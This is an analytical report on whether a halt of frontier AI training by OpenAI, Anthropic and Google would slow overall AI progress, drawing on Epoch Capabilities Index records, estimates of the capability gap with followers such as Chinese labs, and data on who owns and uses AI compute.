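# Concentration of frontier AI development and whether a porous halt slows the whole field

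## The argument from concentration, and what it has to show

Frontier AI development means training general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of this work and control much of the computing power, research talent and money it requires. If these companies stopped training new models while smaller and foreign developers carried on, AI progress as a whole might slow, because most of the people and machines behind it would have stopped. Or the other developers might catch up within months and continue at the old speed.

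Until recently this question was mainly theoretical. Then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI agreeing with him. Both companies held back some of their own training that year, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies backed a petition for an international framework that could throttle development. Amodei calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). But a full stop by the leading companies is the clearest case to reason about, and a partial slowdown by them has the same weakness in a milder form.

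### How a frontier model is made

To develop a new model, researchers first train many smaller ones to find out which changes in design, data or training method are worth keeping, because a wrong choice in the large run wastes months. They then start the large run, called pre-training, in which the model learns to predict huge quantities of text and other data. This gives it broad knowledge but little skill as an assistant. Further training shapes its behaviour and teaches it to reason, write software or use tools. After testing, the company releases the model and serves it to users from data centres. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Amodei said in an interview from the time of the Claude 3.5 models that pre-training alone could take months and tens of thousands of specialised chips, and that human experts then had to review and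 score the model's answers.

All of these steps use compute, the industry's word for computing power. The experiments are easy to overlook here. A developer with few chips trains a smaller final model and also tries fewer ideas on the way to it. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), holds that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, so that a developer's speed depends mainly on how many experiments it can run at once and how soon the results come back. (Anthropic has a great deal of hardware. A company with less might give cleverness more of the credit.)

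Developers still need researchers to decide which experiments are worth running, but models now do much of the other work. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, so a leading company now uses its current model to build its next one. Developers also need money for chips and researchers. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them extending years ahead.

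### The premises

A *porous halt* is a stop to frontier training that binds the leading developers but leaves others free to continue. The *leaders* are the developers that set capability records, and the halt would stop them. The *followers* are the developers behind them that would keep training, whether smaller companies in the same country or companies abroad. Some real proposals take this form. In a September 2026 statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the frontier laboratories to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing their work. A company that agrees to stop and then trains in secret poses a separate problem of verification.

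The case that a porous halt would slow AI as a whole runs as follows:

1. Few organisations advance the frontier.
2. Those organisations hold most of the inputs: chips, researchers and money.
3. If they stopped, the inputs would not quickly pass to others.
4. Followers depend partly on the leaders for their own progress.
5. So stopping the leaders slows the field, even though others continue.

Observers of the industry often take the first premise for granted. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto writes that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate progress at the frontier, and he thinks the rest will find it hard to catch up. He infers that the United States could slow down without losing its position to China.

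The usual measure of how concentrated inputs are is the *concentration ratio*, the share of a total that belongs to the largest few holders. In an invented field of ten developers with 100 units of chips, the three largest have 40, 25 and 15, so the three-firm concentration ratio is 80%. The other seven share the remaining 20, and none has more than 5. If the three largest stop and their chips stand idle, the field loses four-fifths of its computing power, and the largest developer still at work has at most an eighth of what the leader had. The size of that developer matters as much as the ratio, because seven companies with small stocks of chips cannot run one large experiment unless they pool them.

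A concentration ratio depends on what is counted. A company may own a large share of all chips but use most of them to serve customers, so its share of the chips used for research could be quite different. The ratio also describes the field before the halt. If the owners of the 80 idle units rented half of them to the other seven developers, the followers would have three times the chips they started with. The same doubt applies to talent and money, because researchers can change employers and investors can fund other companies. Followers could also buy new chips. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, notes in a series of essays on the alignment problem that the supply chain for advanced chips has very few companies in it, such as ASML and TSMC. A government could use that bottleneck to restrain followers, but in a porous halt none does, and chipmakers keep selling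 to whoever is still buying.

Amodei partly concedes that followers depend on leaders when he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also supports stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. These measures would be of little use if followers learned nothing from the leaders.

The argument rests more heavily on the followers' dependence on the leaders than it first appears. Suppose the followers have stayed eight months behind the leaders for several years. They are then progressing as fast as the leaders with a fraction of the chips. Perhaps chips matter less than the leaders believe, and a small developer can do nearly as well alone. A halt would then delay the field once, by eight months, and have no further effect. Or perhaps the followers keep up by copying, and would slow to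 whatever pace their own resources allow if they had nobody to copy. The gap is consistent with both explanations, but a halt would do little unless the second is right. Figures on who owns which resources are mostly useful for deciding between them.

### The objection

The reply to the argument from concentration is that followers are only months behind. If the leaders stop, followers soon reach the same point and continue past it, so a halt changes who leads but hardly slows the field.

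Anthropic has applied this reasoning to itself. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one lab could start at once but "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint pause. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, similarly argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, dates that version to 24 February 2026 and notes that the original policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

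The leading companies are indeed close together. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports Amodei's view that even a six-week delay is significant, because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. That gap matters when *one* company stops. A porous halt stops all the leaders together, so the relevant gap is between them and the first developer outside the halt. Each company that joins either leaves that gap unchanged or widens it. The possibility that OpenAI could overtake Anthropic within a season, or the reverse, therefore has little bearing on a halt that binds both. The relevant objection is about developers further behind. Axios reports a common fear among American labs and policymakers that China would take over the frontier, since its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are catching up.

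Catching up is also easier than going further. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei allows, especially if the worry is that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further themselves. He says so only in passing, but whether they could do that is the right question. A developer that reaches the leaders' stopping point using methods the leaders already proved has not yet shown that it can find the next ones.

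Followers might also change their speed once the leaders stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) formally models labs that compete for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all of them have at stake. When one lab in the model cuts its research to the level that a common rule would set, its rivals also slow down, but only part of the way to that level. This result describes incentives under the model's assumptions. A real follower that saw first place within reach could just as well raise more money and speed up.

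### Three outcomes

Much of the disagreement about halts comes from running three claims together:

- The best model in the world, whoever makes it, improves more slowly than it otherwise would. This is what it means for the field to slow.
- The leaders lose their lead.
- The halt is worth its cost.

The first two can both be true. If followers start six months behind and advance at half the leaders' old speed, they need a year to reach the point where the leaders stopped, and then they take the lead. By then the world's best model has not improved for a year, and from then on it improves half as fast as before. The objection that "they would just overtake us" is correct about who leads, but it is not evidence against a slowdown of the whole field.

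*How to think about slowing AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, separates whether a slowdown would delay dangerous AI from whether it would be a good plan. It accepts that dangerous AI would arrive later if all the leading labs slowed down now, but still judges the plan bad because the labs would use up a lead that they will need more in the final stretch before dangerous systems arrive. Carlsmith describes two options for a single developer. It can "burn a lead" by slowing down only as far as its advantage allows, or "drop out of the race" and accept that others will pass it. Anthropic's warning about the developers with the weakest protections is also about safety rather than speed, since the world could become less safe even if progress slowed. Evidence about concentration can't settle whether a halt is worthwhile, because that depends on how dangerous the next models are, who the followers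 are, and what people do with the time.

### The gap and the pace

Two quantities determine whether the field slows and by how much. The *capability gap* is how many months ago the leaders had the capability that followers have now. The *independent pace* is how fast followers would advance with no leader ahead to learn from, divided by the leaders' former pace. An independent pace of one means that followers alone would move the frontier as fast as the leaders did. It could exceed one if enough of the leaders' chips and staff moved to the followers.

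The capability gap is the easier of the two to measure, because both sets of models exist and people can test them. But it counts months of past progress, and followers may need more or less time to cover the same ground. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyzes secret training during an agreed pause, gives one reason. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a violator reaches the frozen frontier sooner, even though it started no closer in capability. An open follower that keeps buying chips during a porous halt gains in the same way.

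Nobody can observe the independent pace while the leaders are still working, but researchers can observe how quickly better methods reduce the compute that a given capability needs. A follower can use those savings without buying more chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the compute needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year, and warns that capabilities would keep rising through better algorithms if only compute were limited. Carlsmith uses a similar estimate, a halving every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

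Both of Carlsmith's figures assume that methods keep improving at the historical rate, which the leaders helped produce. He expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause significantly cuts the total work on capabilities and the compute available for experiments. He also notes that AI systems able to do the research themselves could raise the rate again.

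## Which organisations set the frontier, and how far behind the others are

Measuring the capability gap requires putting models from different companies and years on one scale. Developers compare models with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test tasks that give each model a score between 0 and 100%. Before long, most new models score close to 100% on a given benchmark, so it no longer shows which is more capable, and developers move on to harder tests that the older models never took. To compare models that took different tests, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it likens to a chess player's Elo rating.

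### How the index works

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that three numbers determine a model's score on a benchmark: the model's capability $C$, the benchmark's difficulty $D$, and the benchmark's slope $\alpha$, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability (Epoch AI, *Methodology*).

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

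A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how much better a slightly stronger model does. In Epoch's worked example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 145 to 150, its expected score goes from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

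Epoch's method, which comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute. A model needs at least four results between 10% and 90% to receive a score.

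The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the *time horizon*. This measure, from the testing organisation METR, is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a person would need. According to Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If the relationship at launch still holds, that is nearly three doublings a year.

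OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the index with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that the order depends on the subject. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. This matters for a halt because a better model speeds up a developer's research most directly by helping with the developer's own software work.

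The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch AI revises them as new results arrive. Fable 5 scores 162.5 in the September 2026 table, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which easily includes the score of the model Fable 5 displaced. Revisions can also change which model held a past record. An earlier edition, which ends with models from December 2025, has Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0. In the September 2026 table, Gemini 3 Pro is slightly behind GPT-5.2 and two points behind GPT-5.2 Pro. A single record is therefore weak evidence of who led that month, and the pattern over three years is much stronger evidence of who leads in general.

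### The record-holders

Three companies have set every record since GPT-4. The table below groups the records by company. The scores come from the September edition, except those of Fable 5.1 and Astra, which come from Lee's slightly later one.

| Lead began | Developer | Record models and scores |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 (126.2) |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (126.5) |
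| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo (127.6), GPT-4o (128.8) |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini (136.6), o1 (142.7) |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 (147.1), o3-pro (147.5), GPT-5 (150.0), GPT-5 Pro (150.3) |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1), GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) |
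| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (162.5), Claude Fable 5.1 (164) |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (166) |

That makes 20 records: 14 for OpenAI, 4 for Anthropic and 2 for Google. About twenty other developers have models in the index, including Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but none has led it. Without its Pro versions, which use more computing power on each answer, OpenAI would still have 12 records. It also held the record for about 80% of the days between GPT-4's release and the start of September 2026.

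The tally may already be out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version of Fable on 9 November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts Fable 5.2 first among public models on a different index, by the testing company Artificial Analysis. That ranking is not an ECI record, but Fable 5.2 is the obvious candidate to set the next one.

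GPT-4 led for about a year, and no later model has come close to that. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. In eight of those changes OpenAI replaced its own model, so the lead passed from one company to another only nine times.

For the 13 records that OpenAI set before September 2026, the median time until another company's model scored higher was 104 days. It took 38 days after GPT-4o and seven months after o3, the longest wait since GPT-4. If OpenAI alone had stopped, the best score would typically have stood still for about three and a half months, provided its rivals carried on as they did. A halt by Google alone would have caused an even shorter delay, because OpenAI passed Google's two records after 16 and 23 days. These figures support Anthropic's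 remark that a pause by one lab mostly changes who the front-runner is.

The three companies have contributed unequally to the frontier's gains. OpenAI's records account for 29 of the 36 points gained between GPT-4 and Fable 5, and two of its models, o1-mini and o1, account for almost 13 of those. Those two were early *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A tally of records treats them like any other release, even though the index rose 6 points a year for models without this ability and 14 points a year for the line that o1-mini began. If OpenAI had stopped in the summer of 2024, another company might have taken the same step a few months later or much later, and the index can't show which.

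### Removing the leaders from the table

One can ask the index what would be left without the leaders. Delete OpenAI's models, find the best remaining score, and divide the fall by 14 points a year to turn it into months. Then do the same without Anthropic and Google. The answer depends a great deal on the date:

| Date | Best model | Best without OpenAI | Best without all three |
|---|---|---|---|
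| 1 January 2025 | o1 (142.7) | Gemini 2.0 Flash (135.2): 6.4 months lower | DeepSeek-V3 (133.1): 8.2 months lower |
| 1 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1): 1.7 months lower | xAI's Grok 4 (146.9): 7.0 months lower |
| 1 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | Claude Opus 4.7 (155.9): 5.0 months lower | Meta's Muse Spark (152.6): 7.8 months lower |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5): no fall | Moonshot's Kimi K3 (157.3): 4.4 months lower |

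Two days after the last of these dates, Astra's release would have changed the bottom row again. OpenAI's absence would then have cost two points, or 1.7 months, and the absence of all three companies about seven months. (The second figure mixes two editions of the index and could be off by half a month or so.)

People could still use Fable 5 during a halt, so the months in the last column are better read as the time the world's best model would go without improving if followers kept gaining 14 points a year. On these four dates, that time is between four and eight months.

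The bottom row also suggests that Google was no longer ahead of the followers, at least with the models it had released. Its best model in September's table, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 157.1, just below Kimi K3. If OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped on that day and Google had not, the standstill would have been just as long. Models from Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta all trailed Kimi K3 by about two points or less. Adding xAI and Meta to the halt would therefore have made no difference, and adding Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, would have lengthened the standstill by only about three weeks. Because the followers are so close together, a government that wanted a longer standstill would have to restrain most of them at once.

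These numbers are not a forecast, partly because the exercise removes the leaders' models but keeps whatever other developers learned from them. That may make the followers look more self-sufficient than they are. For example, with OpenAI's models deleted, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, becomes the best model in the world for five weeks, until the release of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But R1 came out four months after OpenAI had shown with o1-mini and o1-preview that reasoning models worked. Without OpenAI, DeepSeek might have built R1 later or not at all.

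The table can also make the followers look weaker than they would be after a halt, because it describes the field on the day of the halt and most of the effects that would help them come later. Chips, staff and money could pass to them, and the leaders' last models would remain on sale for them to copy or use in their own research.

### How far behind the followers are

Published estimates of the gap range from about one month to more than a year. The longest series, from Epoch AI, shows that Chinese developers have trailed American capabilities by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, were three to six months behind the frontier, according to Tom's Hardware. The gap looks wider in computer security. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open-weight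 model, GLM-5.3 by the Chinese company Z.ai, at the level that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, found that Kimi K3, at its release in July 2026, was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the American frontier on Artificial Analysis' index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Artificial Analysis' index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and does not account for how hard each benchmark is. Kimi K3 was strong on such tasks but weak on hard mathematics, where early results from Epoch placed it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The ECI is broader and seems better for judging whether a follower could take over frontier research, though neither index tests research ability directly.

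Moonshot's own comparison was even more favourable to Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills, and none tested long documents or security.

Percentage estimates of the gap can't be converted into months without knowing which tests they are based on. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put Chinese models 6% behind in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. But a lead of five ECI points, about four months of progress, is worth 10 percentage points on WeirdML, 24 on ARC-AGI, and almost nothing on a test that both models have nearly mastered. A percentage gap can therefore shrink while the lag in months stays constant, because the models are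 getting close to mastering the tests. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people kept describing China as catching up over the past year, even though evaluations consistently had Chinese models months behind.

Even with one index and one pair of countries, the estimated lag depends on how the analyst counts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7. OpenAI had reached 136.6 with o1-mini some four months earlier and 142.7 with o1 about one month earlier, and no American model scored in between, so either four months or one is a defensible figure for R1's lag. Analysts can report both figures as a range, as scaling01 does, or fit a smooth trend through each country's models, which gives six months for Kimi K3. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3 was at least 4.4 months behind on the day it came out. By 1 September no follower had beaten it, and nearly six months had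 gone by since GPT-5.4 Pro passed its score.

### Looking backward and looking forward

All of these estimates are backward-looking, because the capability gap is defined that way. Someone planning a halt needs the forward-looking gap, which is the time followers will take to reach the leaders' current capabilities.

For past records, the forward gap can be measured as the time between a record set by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and the first model from any other company to beat it. Those three companies set 18 records before September 2026, and others had beaten 15 of them by 1 September. The median gap was just under six months. The shortest was ten weeks, after GPT-4o, and the longest was sixteen months, between GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta, Microsoft and xAI were the first to beat some of the records, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were the first to beat others. The forward gap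 has therefore been about as long as the backward one, as one would expect if followers have been improving at roughly the same rate as the leaders.

The rates at which individual developers are improving are consistent with this. scaling01 estimates that Z.ai was gaining 16 ECI points a year and Moonshot just under 14, compared with 14 for OpenAI. Anthropic was the exception, gaining 18 to 25 points a year depending on whether the estimate includes Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners in April 2026. He estimates Mythos Preview's score at 161 and expects Chinese models to reach that level in March 2027, eleven months after its launch. He projects shorter lags for Moonshot and Z.ai individually, just under nine months each, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months for Z.ai.

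All of these waits come from years when followers had newer models ahead of them to use and study. The forward gap therefore gives a rough estimate of how long the standstill after a halt would last, though the estimate may be too short. It does not measure how fast the followers would advance on their own afterwards.

### Why the true gap is probably larger

The ECI dates a model by its release, but the leading developers have their models earlier. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, which is the date the index uses. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. That model is not among the record-holders because Epoch had no score for it, although at 161 it would have taken the lead from GPT-5.4 Pro. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that when Anthropic released those models in November,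 it was already using a newer one internally, though he thinks the two are reasonably close in capability.

Followers also have unreleased models, so the real gap differs from the public one only by the difference in release delays. scaling01 thinks American labs test for safety much more thoroughly, which could add another month to the real gap. A halt on training would not stop the leaders from releasing models they had already finished, so the public frontier could keep rising for some months after the halt began, and the followers' target would rise with it.

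Benchmark scores introduce another bias, because developers can train models specifically for well-known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Epoch counters this by running its own evaluations and using independent leaderboards, but these do little to correct for models trained for the tests.

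The combined effect of these biases is hard to estimate. Known release delays range from weeks to about four months, and nobody has measured the effect of benchmark tuning on the index as a whole. Both biases make the gap look smaller, so the seven-month average more likely understates than overstates how far behind Chinese developers are. Tom's Hardware reported in late 2026 that the gap could widen to nine months.

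## How concentrated computing power is, and whether it would pass to others

Amazon owns the chips in the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, and Anthropic uses them. If Anthropic stopped training, Amazon could rent the chips to another developer, unless the halt also bound Amazon. Most of the industry works like this. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and Google's AI lab shares its parent company's chips with search, advertising and a large rental business. The concentration of compute therefore differs greatly depending on whether it is measured by owner or by user.

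### Who owns the chips

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users* (2026), counts them in *H100-equivalents*. It divides a chip's specified number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's recent TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit is based on specified speed and doesn't account for software or networking.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American data-centre owners, or *hyperscalers* (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This was still its latest ownership figure at the end of November 2026. Google had about a quarter of the world's AI compute, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers,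 and their share has been falling.

These estimates count a rented chip as belonging to the cloud company that owns it, even if one lab uses it for years. They leave out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling probably doesn't change the gap much, since estimates of smuggled chips run to tens or hundreds of thousands and the gap is in the millions. Renting abroad could change it more.

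### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates all the compute that each of five labs used for research, training and serving users at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the developer formerly called xAI, now owned by SpaceX. The last column divides each lab's median estimate by 16 million, the middle of Epoch AI's three figures for the world total.

| Lab | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
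|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |
| Sum of the medians | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that the quality of these numbers varies a lot from lab to lab. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres could supply 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert gigawatts into chips, Epoch AI uses the approximate power draw of each chip type and assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. As a check, it also divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by rental prices, which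 gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.74 million from the power-based estimate.

The estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in the figure, and it fits poorly with Anthropic's reported cloud spending, which was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip, which would help explain the mismatch.

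For Google, Epoch AI works down from the parent company. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were installed and running, and DeepMind had the use of perhaps 46% of those. The last percentage involves a good deal of guesswork. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but part of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and part of the other half runs advertising and search. The Meta estimate has the same weakness, because Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI is simpler, since most of its compute sat in two data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, whose chip counts the company has stated. (The documentation puts SpaceXAI slightly higher than the table, at 635,000, to allow for the chance that part of an extension was already running.)

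The labs' share of the world's compute depends on how many chips were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. The five labs' 6.1 million is 31% of the chips sold, 38% of those running if the delay is three months, and 51% if it is six.

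The 51% is probably still too high, because the estimates for Google and Meta also start from chips sold and a six-month delay would lower them too. With that delay applied to both, the five labs' total falls to about 5.7 million, or 48% of the world total. With the three-month delay, their share would reach 55% only if every lab were at the top of its interval. So the five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of what the world had. Other developers, companies serving open-weight models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and research in biology and robotics used the rest.

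The leading labs' share of the world's computing power is growing. OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year, while the world's stock has tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that together start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing at OpenAI's rate have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch doesn't expect growth to continue so smoothly, because labs with that much of the world's compute could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Even so, a halt in 2028 could stop a much larger share of the world's compute than a halt today.

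### What a halt would reach

A training halt that bound the three record-setters, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would let them go on serving users. It would idle only their R&D compute, the chips used for experiments and training runs. At the end of 2025 their labs used about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, or 28% of the world's 16 million. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and serving in 2025. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on R&D, and Google's accounts are weak evidence that DeepMind's R&D used around a million H100-equivalents. The three labs' R&D compute comes to roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents, about a sixth of the world total.

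Some of the developers left outside such a halt would be large. In the invented field of ten developers described earlier, the largest one outside the halt had at most an eighth of the leader's chips, whereas in the real field Meta's lab had 57% of OpenAI's. SpaceXAI was smaller at the end of 2025, but by mid-2026 it had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents available, even after renting out an entire data centre.

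Yet both companies' models trailed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in September 2026. All Chinese companies together owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly as many as Meta's lab alone used, and Moonshot had only part of that plus whatever it rented. Compute clearly doesn't determine how the companies behind the leaders rank, so the leaders' share of the chips is weaker evidence of their share of the progress.

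A halt could instead bind the owners of chips. If the five hyperscalers refused to host frontier training for anyone, the rule would cover 71% of the world's AI compute, including chips that no leading lab was using. It would also reach followers abroad. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that covers AI risk, reports that the Chinese company Tencent has a deal to rent top chips from Oracle. The rule would not cover the other 29% of compute, which is nearly as much as the five labs used at the end of 2025. But those chips belong to many companies, and a large training run needs a lot of chips in one place.

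### The largest sites

During a training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, which is easiest when they are all at one site. Developers can spread a run over several sites, but the engineering is harder. The number of very large data centres is therefore a better indicator of who could train a frontier model than the total number of chips.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 follows with 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For scale, San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. These capacity figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. About four in five should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Colossus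 2 has the most computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because its chips do more computing per watt than the Amazon chips in New Carlisle.

Data that Epoch AI released in June 2026 make it possible to count the sites above a given size:

| Capacity in June 2026 | Tracked sites | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100,000 H100-equivalents | 25 | Colossus 1, Alibaba's Zhangbei |
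| At least 300,000 | 7 | Microsoft's two Fairwater sites, Google's Pryor |
| At least 500,000 | 4 | Meta's Prometheus, New Carlisle, Colossus 2, Abilene |

Of the 25 sites, only three had no listed connection with Microsoft or one of the five labs. Alibaba owns one, the cloud company CoreWeave has one in Denton, Texas, and DayOne has one in Nusajaya, Malaysia. The count is a minimum, since Epoch AI's site data covered only 44% of the world's AI compute even after Epoch added more sites in September. The missing sites are mostly smaller but could include a few large ones.

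The leading companies rarely disclose how large a site they need for a frontier training run, so the requirement is unclear. Meta used 32,000 H100s for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it described in 2025, and xAI used 20,000 for the earlier Grok 2. Dozens of sites could handle runs of that size. If the best models of 2026 needed ten times as many chips, only about seven sites would be large enough, all owned by American companies.

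An AI data centre doesn't remain among the largest for long. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. Colossus 1, with 200,000 H100-equivalents, was the largest AI data centre in the world until June 2025, and Colossus 2 now has nearly six times that capacity. A follower that kept only its present site would soon have far less capacity than the leaders were used to. In a halt, though, the size of the leaders' next training run would no longer matter, because the follower would need only enough computing power for its own.

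### Why the American advantage is 5, 10 or 16 times

Most worries about a porous halt concern China, and published figures for America's compute advantage over China differ by a factor of three. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributed about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers to the United States and 15% to China, a fivefold advantage. It also found that Britain, Germany and Japan, once strong in supercomputing, had become marginal. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American advantage at roughly tenfold, although a chart in the same commentary shows shares of 77% and 12%, a ratio of little more than six. 80,000 Hours puts the advantage at 16 times.

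Part of the difference comes from dates, because China's share has shrunk as American companies have expanded. The rest comes from whether chips are counted by location, owner or user. The supercomputer study counts by location and warns that a machine's users may be in another country. By ownership, the five hyperscalers have 71% and China has 5%, a ratio of about 14, and including SpaceX, CoreWeave and other American owners could easily bring it to 16.

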